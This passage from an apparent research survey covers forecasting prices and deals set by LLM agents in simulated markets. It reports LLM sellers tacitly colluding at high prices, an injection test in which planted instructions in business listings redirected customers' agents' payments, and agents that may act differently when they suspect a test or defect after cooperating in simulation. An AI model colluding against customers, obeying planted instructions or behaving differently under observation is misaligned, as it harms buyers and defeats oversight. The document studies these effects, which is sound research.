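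Re-estimating at least takes little work in games this simple. Araujo and Uhlig's design has 16 combinations of sum, role and opponent with 50 repetitions each, so measuring a new model as a proposer takes 800 short prompts. In a pricing game with hundreds of rounds, the agent's situation also depends on everything both sellers have done before, and there are too many possible histories for such a grid to cover.

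## Building a simulation of the agents

A forecaster who cannot list every possible history can have the agents generate histories by playing the game. The artificial market, or sandbox, has to resemble the real one in every way that affects the forecast.

The forecaster first settles which question the simulation should answer, because that determines which details matter. Sending two purchasing agents to the same suppliers may be enough to rank them. A forecast of next year's price level also needs a demand curve that fits the actual market, and a forecast of rare losses needs thousands of negotiations. Writing the question down early, including the size of change that would matter, also makes it harder to pick out the most striking of many results afterwards.

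### Copying the agents and their market

The next step is to copy the deployment settings. Bichler and colleagues tested which settings affect prices most. They began with agents much like those of Fish and colleagues, which set a price every round and see both sellers' past prices, then changed parts of the set-up.

Prices stayed at the monopoly level when the agents had to choose from a fixed list of prices, or state a probability for each price on the list. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the price index, and so did replacing the round-by-round history with a summary. When both of these changes were made and the agents also gave probabilities, which they revised only every 50 rounds, the index was 0.13, close to the competitive level. A forecaster with limited time should therefore reproduce what the agent sees before working on the format of its answers. The effect sizes are rough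 because each version had only five runs and results varied widely between runs.

The simulation should use the agents' exact model version and reasoning setting. In a market with identical products, Bichler and colleagues had two sellers based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra compete, one with the full history and one with a summary. Without reasoning, both held the highest allowed price and shared the profit equally. With medium reasoning, the price stayed almost as high, but the seller with the full history took 96% of the profit. Each setting was run only once, but the two results would have led to very different forecasts of who gains.

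A firm can copy its own agent exactly, but it usually has to guess its competitors' prompts and data. It should therefore simulate several plausible versions of their agents.

The forecaster also has to simulate the rest of the market. A demand formula takes almost no compute to run and lets the forecaster calculate the competitive and monopoly prices. LLM agents acting as customers can read product descriptions and haggle, but the forecaster then has to check their behaviour too. Convenient assumptions can distort the outcome in either case. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Guardrails Look Effective*, audited their own simulation of hotel bookings and found that 43 of their 60 simulated buyers had outside options with a negative value. Such buyers will accept deals that customers with better alternatives would refuse.

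An agent's results can depend heavily on whom it faces, so unless competitors share a vendor, the forecast needs a wider range of opponents than self-play provides. One of Bichler and colleagues' LLM agents took 71% to 72% of the profit against each of four slow-learning algorithms. Another took only 29% against an algorithm that calculated what every possible price would have earned. Scripted opponents are also useful because they follow a fixed rule, so the forecaster knows exactly why they act as they do.

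The horizon should match the forecast period and give the agents time to settle. Fish and colleagues measure the last 50 of the 300 rounds in every run, which treats all runs alike. Keppo and colleagues stop a run once the sellers' prices have stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or at round 1,000. Stopping early saves computing time, but it would miss a later collapse, and prices that keep cycling may never meet the condition. Stopping at round 50 would have led to the wrong forecast in two markets. In one, the LLM agent that got 29% of the profit kept its price high for about 200 rounds before giving up. In the other, which had four LLM sellers, early attempts at high prices failed, but from round 74 all four held the maximum price.

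The measures depend on the research question, but recording every price and offer is useful because the same average price can come from two sellers who never change their prices or from two who undercut each other in cycles. Measures also have to be the same in all conditions. Keppo and colleagues report the average price for runs that met their stopping condition and the lowest price in the last round for runs that didn't, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

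A forecaster who simulates deals should report both sides' gains, because a gain for one side can hide a larger loss for the other. Zhu and Chang's hotel simulation tested two platform rules: sellers could not ask about a buyer's budget, and they could not force optional extras into the basic package. With a seller scripted to maximise profit, the rules raised the average buyer's surplus by 44.0 units but reduced the seller's profit by 68.5, a combined loss of 24.5. With a seller scripted to force unwanted extras on buyers, the rules again raised the average buyer's surplus by 44.0 but reduced the seller's profit by only 25.3, a combined gain of 18.7.

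### Checks before the main runs

Simple checks can show whether the agents are fit for the experiment, starting with whether they understand its rules. Fish and colleagues asked their agents whether pricing below a competitor typically sells more units, and the agents consistently answered yes. This ruled out the explanation that one group of agents charged higher prices because it did not know that undercutting a competitor typically increases sales.

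The agent should also be able to solve the problem without a competitor. If a seller can't find the best price when it has the market to itself, a high price in a market with two sellers may be a mistake rather than tacit collusion. Keppo and colleagues first gave their agents the demand formula, and the agents set prices within 5% of the correct ones. They then hid the formula, and an agent acting as a monopolist learned the best price to within 1% by trial and error. A comparable check for a bargaining agent is whether it refuses a take-it-or-leave-it offer that would lose it money.

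Finally, the agent's behavior should change when its stated objective changes. Keppo and colleagues' agents passed this check. Two sellers told to care only about the current round settled at the competitive price, well below the price that two patient sellers reached.

Zhu and Chang got a less reassuring result with a seller based on the small model Qwen2.5-14B. The seller earned 25.8 with a prompt that stressed compliance, 57.5 with an ordinary instruction to act in its own interest, and 33.8 with a prompt that pushed it harder to make a profit. With the last prompt, it also asked far more questions about the buyer's budget. The test covered only three buyers with two negotiations each, too few to conclude that pushing harder for profit reduces earnings. But Zhu and Chang had no basis for calling the agent a profit-maximising seller.

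### How many runs are enough

Suppose the true collusion index is 0.6 when sellers see each other's prices and 0.5 when they don't. The forecaster runs each version n times and compares the averages. Each run counts as one observation, however many rounds it has, because every price depends on the prices before it.

If the index varies between runs with a standard deviation of s, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of s√(2/n). For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors. The number of runs per version is therefore

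n = 2 × (2.8 × s/0.1)²

| Standard deviation between runs | Runs needed per version |
| --- | --- |
| **0.07** | 8 |
| **0.10** | 16 |
| **0.20** | 63 |
| **0.30** | 142 |

Very small samples need one or two more runs. The first row is realistic for some markets. When Keppo and colleagues paired a patient seller with an impatient one, the average price of $1.62 had a standard deviation of only 2.3 cents between runs. If both sellers charged the same price, that would mean an index of about 0.49 with a standard deviation of 0.07, so their ten runs would be enough. With a standard deviation of 0.20, ten runs per version can reliably detect only differences of about 0.25 or more. The 126 runs needed in that case are feasible but would take about 1,000 hours of computing if they were similar to Keppo and colleagues' 30 runs on patience, which took about 238 hours.

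The calculation assumes that the average describes a typical run. Suppose instead that half of all runs end at an index of 0.9 and half at 0.1. The average is 0.5, but no run ends near it. The standard deviation is 0.4, and telling 0.5 from 0.6 would take about 250 runs per version. With ten runs, about one experiment in three would have an average of 0.34 or lower, or 0.66 or higher, by chance. It is more useful to forecast that high and low prices are equally likely, and to compare versions by how often each ends high. Plotting every run is usually enough to reveal such clusters.

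One-round games can also need many repetitions. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models in five games. The share of differences between models that it could detect kept rising until about 150 runs per pairing. For question-answering tests, about five repetitions are often enough to stabilise the results.

Striking results from single runs are especially suspect. Zhu and Chang retested the four buyers for whom their platform rules had seemed to work best, with an average gain of 229. When they ran three new negotiations for each buyer with and without the rules, the average gain was 37.6, which they could not distinguish from zero.

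### Changing one setting at a time

If two settings change together, the forecaster cannot tell which one caused the result. In Zhu and Chang's first version, sellers under the platform rules offered a basic package with optional extras, and software picked the best combination for the buyer. Sellers without the rules could offer only a single bundle. The rules appeared to raise the total surplus by 87.4, 35.0 and 28.8 for three sizes of the same model. When all sellers used the same offer format, the rules changed the surplus by +7.2, −13.9 and +23.8. Much of the apparent benefit had come from the offer format.

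Changing one setting at a time can still miss effects that depend on other settings. Hiding rival prices lowered prices when Bichler and colleagues' agents played copies of themselves. But when one agent that could not see its rival's price faced an LLM seller that kept returning to a high price, it found that high prices sold and raised its own price too. The market price averaged 0.26 in that run, while the top of the competitive range was about 0.13. It therefore makes sense to test combinations likely to occur in practice after testing the single changes.

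### Magentic Marketplace

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) applies many of these steps to a whole market. The researchers used it to simulate customers looking for restaurants or contractors, with an LLM agent for each customer and each business. The smaller market had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 and 300. They ran each experiment five times.

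The agents are separate programs that communicate only through a central server. An agent can send the server three kinds of request, which register the agent, list the available actions, or carry out an action. The five actions are searching, sending a text message, proposing an order, paying and receiving messages. Because agents look up the available actions as they run, researchers can add a new one, such as a refund, without rewriting the existing agents. Researchers can also replace any LLM agent with a scripted one.

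Each customer wants one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. An order that meets every requirement is worth twice the items' average price to the customer, and any other order is worth nothing. If the items cost $11 on average, a suitable order is worth $22, so a customer who pays $10 for it gains a surplus of $12. A customer who pays $8 for an unsuitable order loses $8. Bansal and colleagues mainly measure the customers' total surplus, which leaves out the businesses' profits.

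With perfect search, where the software gave each customer's agent the three best-matching businesses, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible surplus. In a more realistic version, the agents wrote their own queries and got pages of ten results based on menu items. Customers did worse, but the leading commercial models still beat a rule that buys from the cheapest business with the right menu and ignores the other requirements.

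In the larger restaurant market, raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced the customers' surplus by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however long the list was. The open model Qwen3-14B did badly even with perfect search. It sometimes stopped before paying or bought repeatedly without any clear criterion, so checking whether it understood the rules would have excluded it.

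The largest bias was toward the proposal that arrived first. Agents chose it 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues report a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding first. The bias was weakest when GPT-4.1 chose a contractor, where the first proposal won 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a 4.5-fold advantage.

A standard equilibrium model would probably not have included this bias, because it would assume that buyers compare all the offers and take the best. The order of arrival could then matter only between equally good offers. An analyst could have chosen a model with search costs, in which buyers stop at the first acceptable offer, but would have had little reason to, since these agents were instructed to find the lowest price and waiting did their customers no harm. The payoffs also can't explain why some AI models took the first proposal 60% of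 the time and others always did.

An analyst can add the measured bias to the game. With GPT-4.1's percentages, a contractor with a margin of $5 expects to earn $3.00 per customer if it responds first and $0.67 if it responds third. It would pay up to $2.33 per customer to respond first instead of third, so sellers would compete on speed as well as price. Bansal and colleagues' simulation could not show this competition developing because neither the agents nor the market adapted to earlier results.

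The researchers also put false instructions into some business descriptions, telling customers' agents to choose those businesses. Few analysts would list this among a seller's actions. With GPT-4o and two small open models, it often redirected all the payments, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so a forecaster would have to measure both weaknesses again in current models.

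### Wording, textbook games and recognising a test

A sandbox can pass all its checks and still give results that depend on incidental wording. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and varied the layout of the text describing their strategic character. Two GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98% of the time with a plain version and 23% with a more descriptive one, over 30 runs each. That is a difference of 75 percentage points, compared with an average of 27 when GPT-5.2 played four scripted opponents. The effect was also larger when agents played each other for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but smaller for a DeepSeek model. Testing a new wording on one agent alone can therefore greatly underestimate its effect on a market.

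Other evidence on wording is weaker. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that agents played a bluffing game differently under three descriptions of the same incentives. But each version was played only ten times, and only one description used the word "bluff". *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found no significant change when a game about contributing to a common fund was presented as a story about a community project. But the story version was run only once, and 46% of the agents based on OpenAI's o1-mini were free riders in that version, compared with 69% in the original.

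A firm that knows its agent's prompt should use it word for word in the simulation. For competitors' agents, the forecaster can try several wordings and treat the spread in the results as part of the forecast's uncertainty.

Well-known games are another problem, because their solutions may be in a model's training data. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that the small model Qwen3.5-9B solved well-known games perfectly. They also gave it random payoff tables without names and counted a success if at least one of four answers came close to an equilibrium. It succeeded in 34% of games with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five.

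Researchers often disguise the game so that models are less likely to recognise it. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), the prompts mention neither the game's name nor a prison, though a model might still recognise the payoffs. Recognition doesn't fully explain how models play. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models know much of the research on the repeated prisoner's dilemma but still adapt their play to different opponents.

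Bare payoff tables can also make agents more likely to choose equilibrium actions. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) found that adding explicit payoffs to realistic scenarios raised the share of equilibrium choices by 7.7 percentage points, averaged over 14 models. In prisoner's dilemmas that consisted only of payoffs, models chose the equilibrium action about 91% of the time. An abstract sandbox may therefore make equilibrium forecasts look more accurate than they'd be in a real market.

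The standard logit market carries a similar risk, because researchers have published results for it since 2020 and its competitive price of $1.47 may be in the training data. Fish and colleagues multiply all prices by a randomly chosen factor of 1, 3.2 or 10, which makes a memorised answer less useful.

An agent may also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025) and Hua and colleagues (2026) studied this evaluation awareness. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) points out that it is hard to control for, because the line between the laboratory and real life is less clear for a language model than for a person. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) reports a search of the written output of 1,680 agent runs for signs of it. Most matches for words such as "simulation" were ordinary task language. The clear cases came mostly from Gemini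 Pro, which in those cases usually refused the task or completed it safely. The search could not detect suspicions that an agent did not write down.

These tasks tested for unsafe behaviour, so they don't show how often a pricing agent suspects a test. If an agent does suspect one and prices more cautiously, the simulation will understate real prices. The best protection is probably to use real product names, sales histories and message formats. A pricing agent sees its market only through the text it receives, so if that text is the same as in deployment, the agent has little evidence that it is being tested.

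Even an accurate simulation can become outdated when a vendor updates the model, because closely related models sometimes behave in opposite ways. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each chooses whether to swerve or drive straight. Mammadli and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite 4.1 drove straight in 96% of rounds, while the 3-billion and 30-billion versions never did. But Fish and colleagues still found prices above the competitive level when they repeated their GPT-4 experiment with GPT-5.2, a model several generations newer. A forecaster should record the exact version and repeat the checks and some of the full runs after every update.

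### When the agents can simulate each other

Competitors can build sandboxes too. A firm that knows which model and prompt another firm uses can run a copy of that firm's agent to find out what it will do. This changes the game because simulating the other player becomes one of the available actions.

Kovařík and colleagues give the example of Alice, who is deciding whether to let an AI agent from the company Bobble manage her savings of $100,000. If she trusts the agent and it cooperates, she and Bobble gain $25,000 each. If it defects, she loses $100,000 and Bobble gains $150,000. Without simulation, Bobble would probably have the agent defect, so Alice walks away. Now suppose she can pay $7,000 to simulate the agent first and learn what it will do.

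Let d be the probability that Bobble defects. In thousands of dollars, trusting it blindly gives Alice 25(1 − d) − 100d on average. Simulating first gives her 25(1 − d) − 7, since she walks away from a defector. These are equal when d is 7%. Bobble earns 25 by cooperating. Defecting earns it 150 if Alice trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates, so both choices earn it the same on average when she trusts blindly one time in six. In this equilibrium, Alice simulates five times in six and gains $16,250 on average, while Bobble gains $25,000. The old equilibrium, in which she walks away without simulating, still exists.

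Alice simulates five times in six at any cost between zero and $20,000, so making simulation cheaper would not lead her to use it more. Only the agent's defection rate changes with the cost. Simulation can benefit one player at the other's expense, as when a seller runs a copy of a buyer's agent to find the highest price it will accept. It can also harm both players if their cooperation depends on privacy.

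The example assumes that Alice learns the agent's exact action. LLM agents respond partly at random, so a copy may reveal only how likely each action is. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) shows that simulation then no longer helps in the basic trust game. In the paper's version, cooperation earns each side $20,000, and a defecting agent takes $100,000 from Alice. The agent's owner can choose an agent that cooperates just over 83% of the time, which is barely enough to make trusting it worthwhile. Alice's expected gain is then too small to cover the cost of simulating, so she doesn't simulate and walks away, as she would if simulation were unavailable.

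Simulation helps again if Alice can trust the agent partially, by taking a safer but less profitable arrangement. To win her full trust, the agent now has to cooperate about 88% of the time. This gives her an expected gain of nearly $6,000, enough to pay for a cheap simulation.

The Bobble example also assumes that the agent cannot tell a simulation from the real transaction, or at least cannot act on the difference. An agent that recognised the test could cooperate in the sandbox and then defect in the real transaction. If competitors might copy each other's agents, a forecaster can add simulation to the written game as an action with a cost, or give one agent in the sandbox a tool that runs a copy of the other.

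## Forecasting prices set by language models

Most pricing simulations with language models use the logit market, so a forecaster can compare their results directly with that market's equilibrium prices. With two sellers, the equilibrium price is $1.47 if the sellers care only about the current round, and can be anywhere from $1.47 to the joint monopoly price of $1.92 if they are patient.

### Two copies of the same agent

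In the 300-round experiment by Fish and colleagues, both sellers used copies of the same agent, and the copies could not exchange messages. The cautious prompt contained instructions to explore different strategies but avoid actions that "undermine profitability". The aggressive prompt encouraged risky experiments and included a note that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales. The agents' goal under both prompts was long-run profit, so the equilibrium forecast for each is the whole range from $1.47 to $1.92.

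Over the last 50 rounds, GPT-4 pairs with the cautious prompt earned close to the monopoly profit, and some charged more than the monopoly price. Pairs with the aggressive prompt charged $1.69 on average, which gives a collusion index of about 0.55. Both results are consistent with the theory, but the theory doesn't predict that they would differ. Prices also stayed above the competitive level when demand fluctuated at random and when one seller had a better product.

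In February 2026, the researchers repeated the cautious prompt with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. Over 21 runs, the average price was $1.79 and the median $1.72. The average profit was 27.2, compared with 22.3 at the competitive price and 33.7 at the monopoly price. Two sellers who both charged $1.79 would earn more than that average, about 32.5 each. Either the runs differed a lot or the two sellers in a run often charged different prices, so $1.79 is a poor forecast for any single market.

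Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, kept the same prompts, memory and market but replaced GPT-4 with DeepSeek-V3.1. The cautious prompt again led to clearly higher prices than the aggressive one. But with the cautious prompt, prices exceeded the monopoly price in only about 5% of runs, and did not exceed the competitive price in 24%. With the aggressive prompt, the average price was below the competitive price. A forecast based on the GPT-4 results would have correctly predicted which prompt led to higher prices, but would have overestimated prices under both.

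Other models add to the spread. The two models at the bottom of this table come from Keppo and colleagues, whose prompt states a discount factor of 0.95:

| Agent in both seats | Average price | Distance covered from competitive to monopoly price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **GPT-4, aggressive prompt** | $1.69 | 48% |
| **GPT-5.2, cautious prompt** | $1.79 | 70% |
| **DeepSeek-R1 32B** | $1.80 | 73% |
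| **GPT-5 mini** | $2.31 | 186% |

The GPT-5 mini sellers set prices so high that they missed out on most of the extra profit they could have made. If both charged $2.31, their collusion index would be only 0.14.

### Do the agents hold back for fear of a price war?

In the trigger-strategy account of high prices, sellers don't undercut each other because they expect retaliation. LLM agents write down their plans, so Fish and colleagues could search them for this expectation. Of 88,419 sentences in the GPT-4 agents' plans, only 239 mentioned a price war. Nearly all of those were about avoiding one, and about 60% came from agents given the cautious prompt.

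To test whether such sentences affect prices, the researchers edited the agents' memory. They reset a finished run to the start of one of rounds 2 to 13, erased the agent's notes, replaced its plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it set that round's price again. Over 3,024 repetitions, the price was 3.9 cents higher on average than in the original run. The increase was 5.8 cents with the aggressive prompt and 2.0 cents with the cautious one, perhaps because agents with the cautious prompt were already avoiding price wars without writing about it. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 3.8 cents.

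The second test also shows that erasing the notes cannot explain both results. What an agent writes in its plans influences its price. But the tests measured one decision early in a run, and the 4-cent difference is small compared with the 45-cent gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Fear of a price war is probably only part of the explanation.

The agents reacted only weakly to each other's prices. After the first 100 rounds, if a rival's price was 10 cents lower, an agent with the cautious prompt charged about 1 cent less in the next round, and one with the aggressive prompt 0.2 cents less. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with reward and punishment, but such small reactions would hardly deter a calculating rival. A seller that undercuts the monopoly price once by charging $1.66 gains about 7 in that round. If its rival reacted at the rate estimated for the cautious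 prompt, the seller would lose less than 3 over all later rounds. The estimate comes mostly from ordinary price movements, and agents may react more strongly to a large cut. Still, as with Q-learning, the agents seem to keep prices high without making undercutting unprofitable.

A market with one agent using each prompt supports the same conclusion. Both sellers stayed above the competitive price, but the one with the aggressive prompt charged less and earned more. A firm that knew its competitor was using the cautious prompt would therefore prefer the aggressive one.

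### Unequal patience and unequal data

Keppo and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 32B to test their model's two predictions. Prices should fall if one of two patient sellers becomes impatient, and also if one of them loses access to its rival's past prices.

For two impatient sellers, equilibrium analysis predicts a single price of $1.47, which is what the agents charged. This is the most accurate forecast of a price level in any of these studies. Two patient sellers charged 22% more.

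With one patient and one impatient seller, the average price was $1.62, 10% above the competitive level. The two-price version of the model predicts $1.47, but the theory is more accurate if sellers can choose any price. An impatient seller charges whatever earns it the most in the current round, given the price it expects from its rival, so the patient seller can get it to charge more by keeping its own price above $1.47. According to the demand formula, the patient seller earns the most by charging about $1.64, and the impatient seller's best response is about $1.55. These prices are an equilibrium of the repeated game if the patient seller's discount factor is a little over one half. In a typical run, the agents charged $1.65 and $1.60. The impatient seller charged somewhat more than predicted, but this forecast is much closer than $1.47.

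Unequal data lowered the average price to $1.58, or 7% above the competitive level. Keppo and colleagues predicted this direction, but it does not follow from the model's parameter values. With a discount factor of 0.95, two sellers can sustain even the monopoly price if the less informed one notices just 4% of undercuts in each round. In this market it could notice all of them, because demand never fluctuates and an unexplained drop in sales can only mean that the rival has cut its price. The agent did not make this inference, and in a typical run it stayed at $1.60 and ignored its rival's attempts to raise prices. The rival then undercut it at $1.55. The price therefore fell because one agent was passive, not because deterrence was weaker, as in the model.

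Five runs per condition with GPT-5 mini gave the same directions at very different levels:

| Sellers | DeepSeek-R1 32B | GPT-5 mini | Collusion index for GPT-5 mini, if both charge the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Both patient** | $1.80 | $2.31 | 0.14 |
| **One patient, one impatient** | $1.62 | $2.00 | 0.96 |
| **Unequal data** | $1.58 | $2.09 | 0.83 |
| **Both impatient** | $1.47 | $1.05 | −1.7 |

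Two impatient GPT-5 mini sellers charged barely more than cost, which would be the equilibrium price if their products were identical. The upper rows show that a lower price does not always mean lower profits. Replacing a patient seller with an impatient one lowered the price, as predicted, but the price had been above the monopoly level, so moving back towards that level would have raised the sellers' profits.

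A milder instruction about time had almost no effect on the prices GPT-4 set. Fish and colleagues changed the aggressive prompt to say that profit is always better sooner than later. Over 12 runs the average price was $1.685, compared with $1.689 under the original prompt, though the agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars. The researchers suggest that mentioning the future, even to play it down, may have made the agents think about it more. A simpler explanation is that the theory predicts a fall in price only if patience drops below a threshold, and the new wording is consistent with a discount factor as high as 0.9. Keppo and colleagues compared discount factors of 0.95 and 0, which is close to the largest possible difference.

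Prompts that forbid collusion also have unpredictable effects. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5 mini sellers to avoid tacit collusion, the price fell from $2.31 to $1.04, far below the competitive level. In Garra's experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a warning in the prompt reduced high prices but did not eliminate them. Deducting expected legal damages from the agents' profits worked better and brought prices close to the competitive level. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites a quantity game by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which outside enforcement reduced collusion but a ban in the prompt did not.

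### Three, four and five sellers

Agents with a discount factor of 0.95 could sustain the monopoly price in every market that Keppo and colleagues tested. Economists usually expect collusion to get harder as the number of sellers grows, but even ten sellers need a discount factor of only 0.75 to sustain that price.

The paper reports that prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. But it measures all of these against $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers enter, to $1.37, $1.33 and $1.31, and the monopoly price rises to $2.00, $2.05 and $2.10. Measured against the right benchmarks, the results are:

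| Sellers | Average price | Increase over $1.47, as reported | Increase over the market's own competitive price | Distance covered to the monopoly price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **2** | $1.80 | 22% | 22% | 73% |
| **3** | $2.00 | 36% | 46% | 100% |
| **4** | $1.63 | 11% | 23% | 42% |
| **5** | $1.51 | 3% | 15% | 26% |

Prices were 22% above the competitive level with two sellers and 46% above it with three, partly because the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices was wider with three. If three sellers had covered 73% of that gap, as two did, their price would have been $1.83, or 33% above the competitive level. The wider gap therefore accounts for about 11 of the 24 percentage points. The rest is an increase in collusion, because the three sellers reached the monopoly price. In dollars, the wider gap explains only 3 cents of the 20-cent rise in price.

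The correction also changes the increase for five sellers from 3% to 15%, which no longer looks like competition. Even 15% is probably too low, because the five-seller markets never settled and the paper uses the lowest of their five prices in round 1,000.

The usual expectation held from three to five sellers but not from two to three. It also failed in Bichler and colleagues' single runs with identical products, where three sellers kept undercutting each other and four stayed at the maximum price. Since the sellers were patient enough throughout, the decline in Keppo and colleagues' markets probably owes more to the difficulty of settling on a common price. Markets with two or three sellers took about 200 rounds to settle on one, and markets with four took 542.

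### Four providers' models in one market

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, the cheapest current models from four providers (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash) set prices in a four-seller market. The equilibrium forecast is $1.33 for competing sellers and anything up to $2.05 for patient ones. All sellers have the same costs and product quality, so the analysis gives no reason to expect one model to earn more than another. The paper's hypothesis was that mixing models would reduce collusion, because an agent can predict a copy of itself more easily than a different model.

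All agents got a shortened version of the cautious prompt, with a history of 20 rounds and minimal reasoning. The experiment included one market for each model, with four copies of it, one for each pair of models, with two copies of each, and one with all four models. Each market had 20 runs of 200 rounds.

| Sellers | Average price | Collusion index | Runs in which prices settled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
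| **4 Claude** | $1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| **4 Gemini** | $2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| **4 DeepSeek** | $1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| **4 GPT** | $2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| **2 Gemini, 2 Claude** | $2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| **2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek** | $1.82 | 0.73 | 14 |
| **2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek** | $1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
| **2 Gemini, 2 GPT** | $2.06 | 0.35 | 1 |
| **2 Claude, 2 GPT** | $1.55 | −0.04 | 3 |
| **2 DeepSeek, 2 GPT** | $1.55 | −0.11 | 2 |
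| **1 of each** | $1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

The averages combine runs that ended very differently. Half of the all-DeepSeek markets ended near the competitive price after a series of one-cent undercuts, and the other half settled between $1.60 and $2.20. In 14 of 20 runs, the GPT sellers' prices drifted up to between $2.80 and $3.20, so they lost customers, and those who remained paid more than a cartel would have charged. The GPT sellers' negative index is therefore not a sign that they competed. Two GPT sellers were enough to keep almost any market from settling, because they kept moving a little towards their rivals' prices and the rivals responded.

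Opening prices explain much of the remaining difference in final prices. Every Gemini agent opened at $3.00 and every Claude agent at $2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which these two models almost stopped changing them. Markets with Gemini agents started at higher prices and tended to settle at higher prices too.

But Gemini earned less than the models that followed it. In the markets with DeepSeek, Gemini charged $1.85 on average and DeepSeek $1.79. Under logit demand, a seller that is 6 cents cheaper sells about 27% more, and its margin here is only 7% smaller. DeepSeek's collusion index was 0.87 and Gemini's was 0.59. Gemini could have closed the gap by matching the lower price, but after round 30 it responded to only 22% of new undercuts by cutting its own price.

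Economists have long predicted this pattern, in which a price leader keeps its price high and loses sales to firms that price just below it. Gemini still earned far more than the competitive profit, so leading was not necessarily a mistake. But a competition authority that looked for the firm with the largest gain would identify a follower rather than the leader.

In the two-model markets, the models ranked consistently by profit, with DeepSeek first, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. The paper states that the order is the same when all four models share a market, but its figures for that market are slightly higher for Claude (0.16) than for DeepSeek (0.12). GPT came last in every market it was in because its price tended to be above its rivals' prices just after they cut them and below just after they raised them.

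### One model, opposite results

Deployment settings can matter as much as the choice of model. Bichler and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash in a market with identical products, a unit cost of 0.10 and a maximum price of 0.36. The competitive forecast is a price between 0.10 and about 0.13, whatever the settings.

One version of the agent set a price every round and saw the full history, including its rival's prices. Two copies of it kept prices so high that customers received only 15% of the total gain from trade. Another version saw a summary of its own results and, every 25 or 50 rounds, revised the probabilities it gave to 21 possible prices. Two copies of this version moved to the competitive range, and customers received 95% of the gain. The information agents see matters more than the format of their answers, as the earlier tests of single settings suggested. Agents that saw full histories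 with rival prices discussed the rival in 96% to 99% of their written plans, whether they set one price or gave probabilities. Agents that saw summaries without rival prices did so in only 3% to 6% of their plans.

The second version is regular enough that a much simpler program can stand in for it. Bichler and colleagues built one that works as follows:

1. It gives each price a score based on the profit that price has recently earned.
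2. It lowers the score of prices above the one it has charged most often, with a larger reduction for each step up.
3. It turns the scores into probabilities and adds a small chance of trying slightly higher prices.
4. It mixes the result with the distribution of its own recent prices, so that its behaviour changes slowly.

The researchers fitted the program to nine runs of each market and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until every run had served as the test. When the program replaced the language model, its final average price was off by 0.020 on average, about one and a half steps on the price list. The other simple rules were off by 0.033 to 0.074. A forecaster could use such a program to simulate thousands of markets with almost no computing. But it describes only the version with summaries and would entirely miss the high prices in the other version.

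Mixing agents with different settings did not produce prices halfway between those each setting produced alone. In one run, an agent with the full history held the maximum price. Its rival, which gave probabilities every round and also saw the first agent's price, matched that price in two thirds of rounds and went one step lower in the rest. Together they earned 98% of the monopoly profit, and the rival took 66% of it. In three-seller markets that combined these two kinds of agent, prices fell to the competitive range. Each mixture was run only once, so these results show what can happen but not how often.

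### Do mixed markets have lower prices?

Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences between sellers make collusion fragile. *Who Leads and Who Collects* finds no significant overall effect of mixing models, with an average collusion index of 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in markets with one model. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also found no reliable effect of pairing different providers' models in their quantity game.

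Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Keppo and colleagues compare a mixed pair with two patient sellers, whereas *Who Leads and Who Collects* compares a mixed market with the average of the corresponding single-model markets. Two patient DeepSeek sellers charged $1.80 and two impatient ones charged $1.47, an average of $1.64, while the mixed pair charged $1.62. By the second measure, unequal patience had little effect, and the price fell from $1.80 because one seller was now impatient. With GPT-5 mini, the average is $1.68 and the mixed pair charged $2.00, so mixing raised the price. The same comparison for unequal data would need a market in which neither seller sees the other's prices, which Keppo and colleagues did not run.

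The experiments also mix different kinds of differences between sellers. Patience and access to data change a seller's goal or information, while two models from different providers can share both. When Keppo and colleagues paired a 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one, both patient, the price was $1.78, almost the same as for two copies of the larger model, but it took more than twice as long to settle. In a typical run, the larger model held a steady price until the smaller one followed, then profited by moving to $1.75, just below the smaller one's $1.80.

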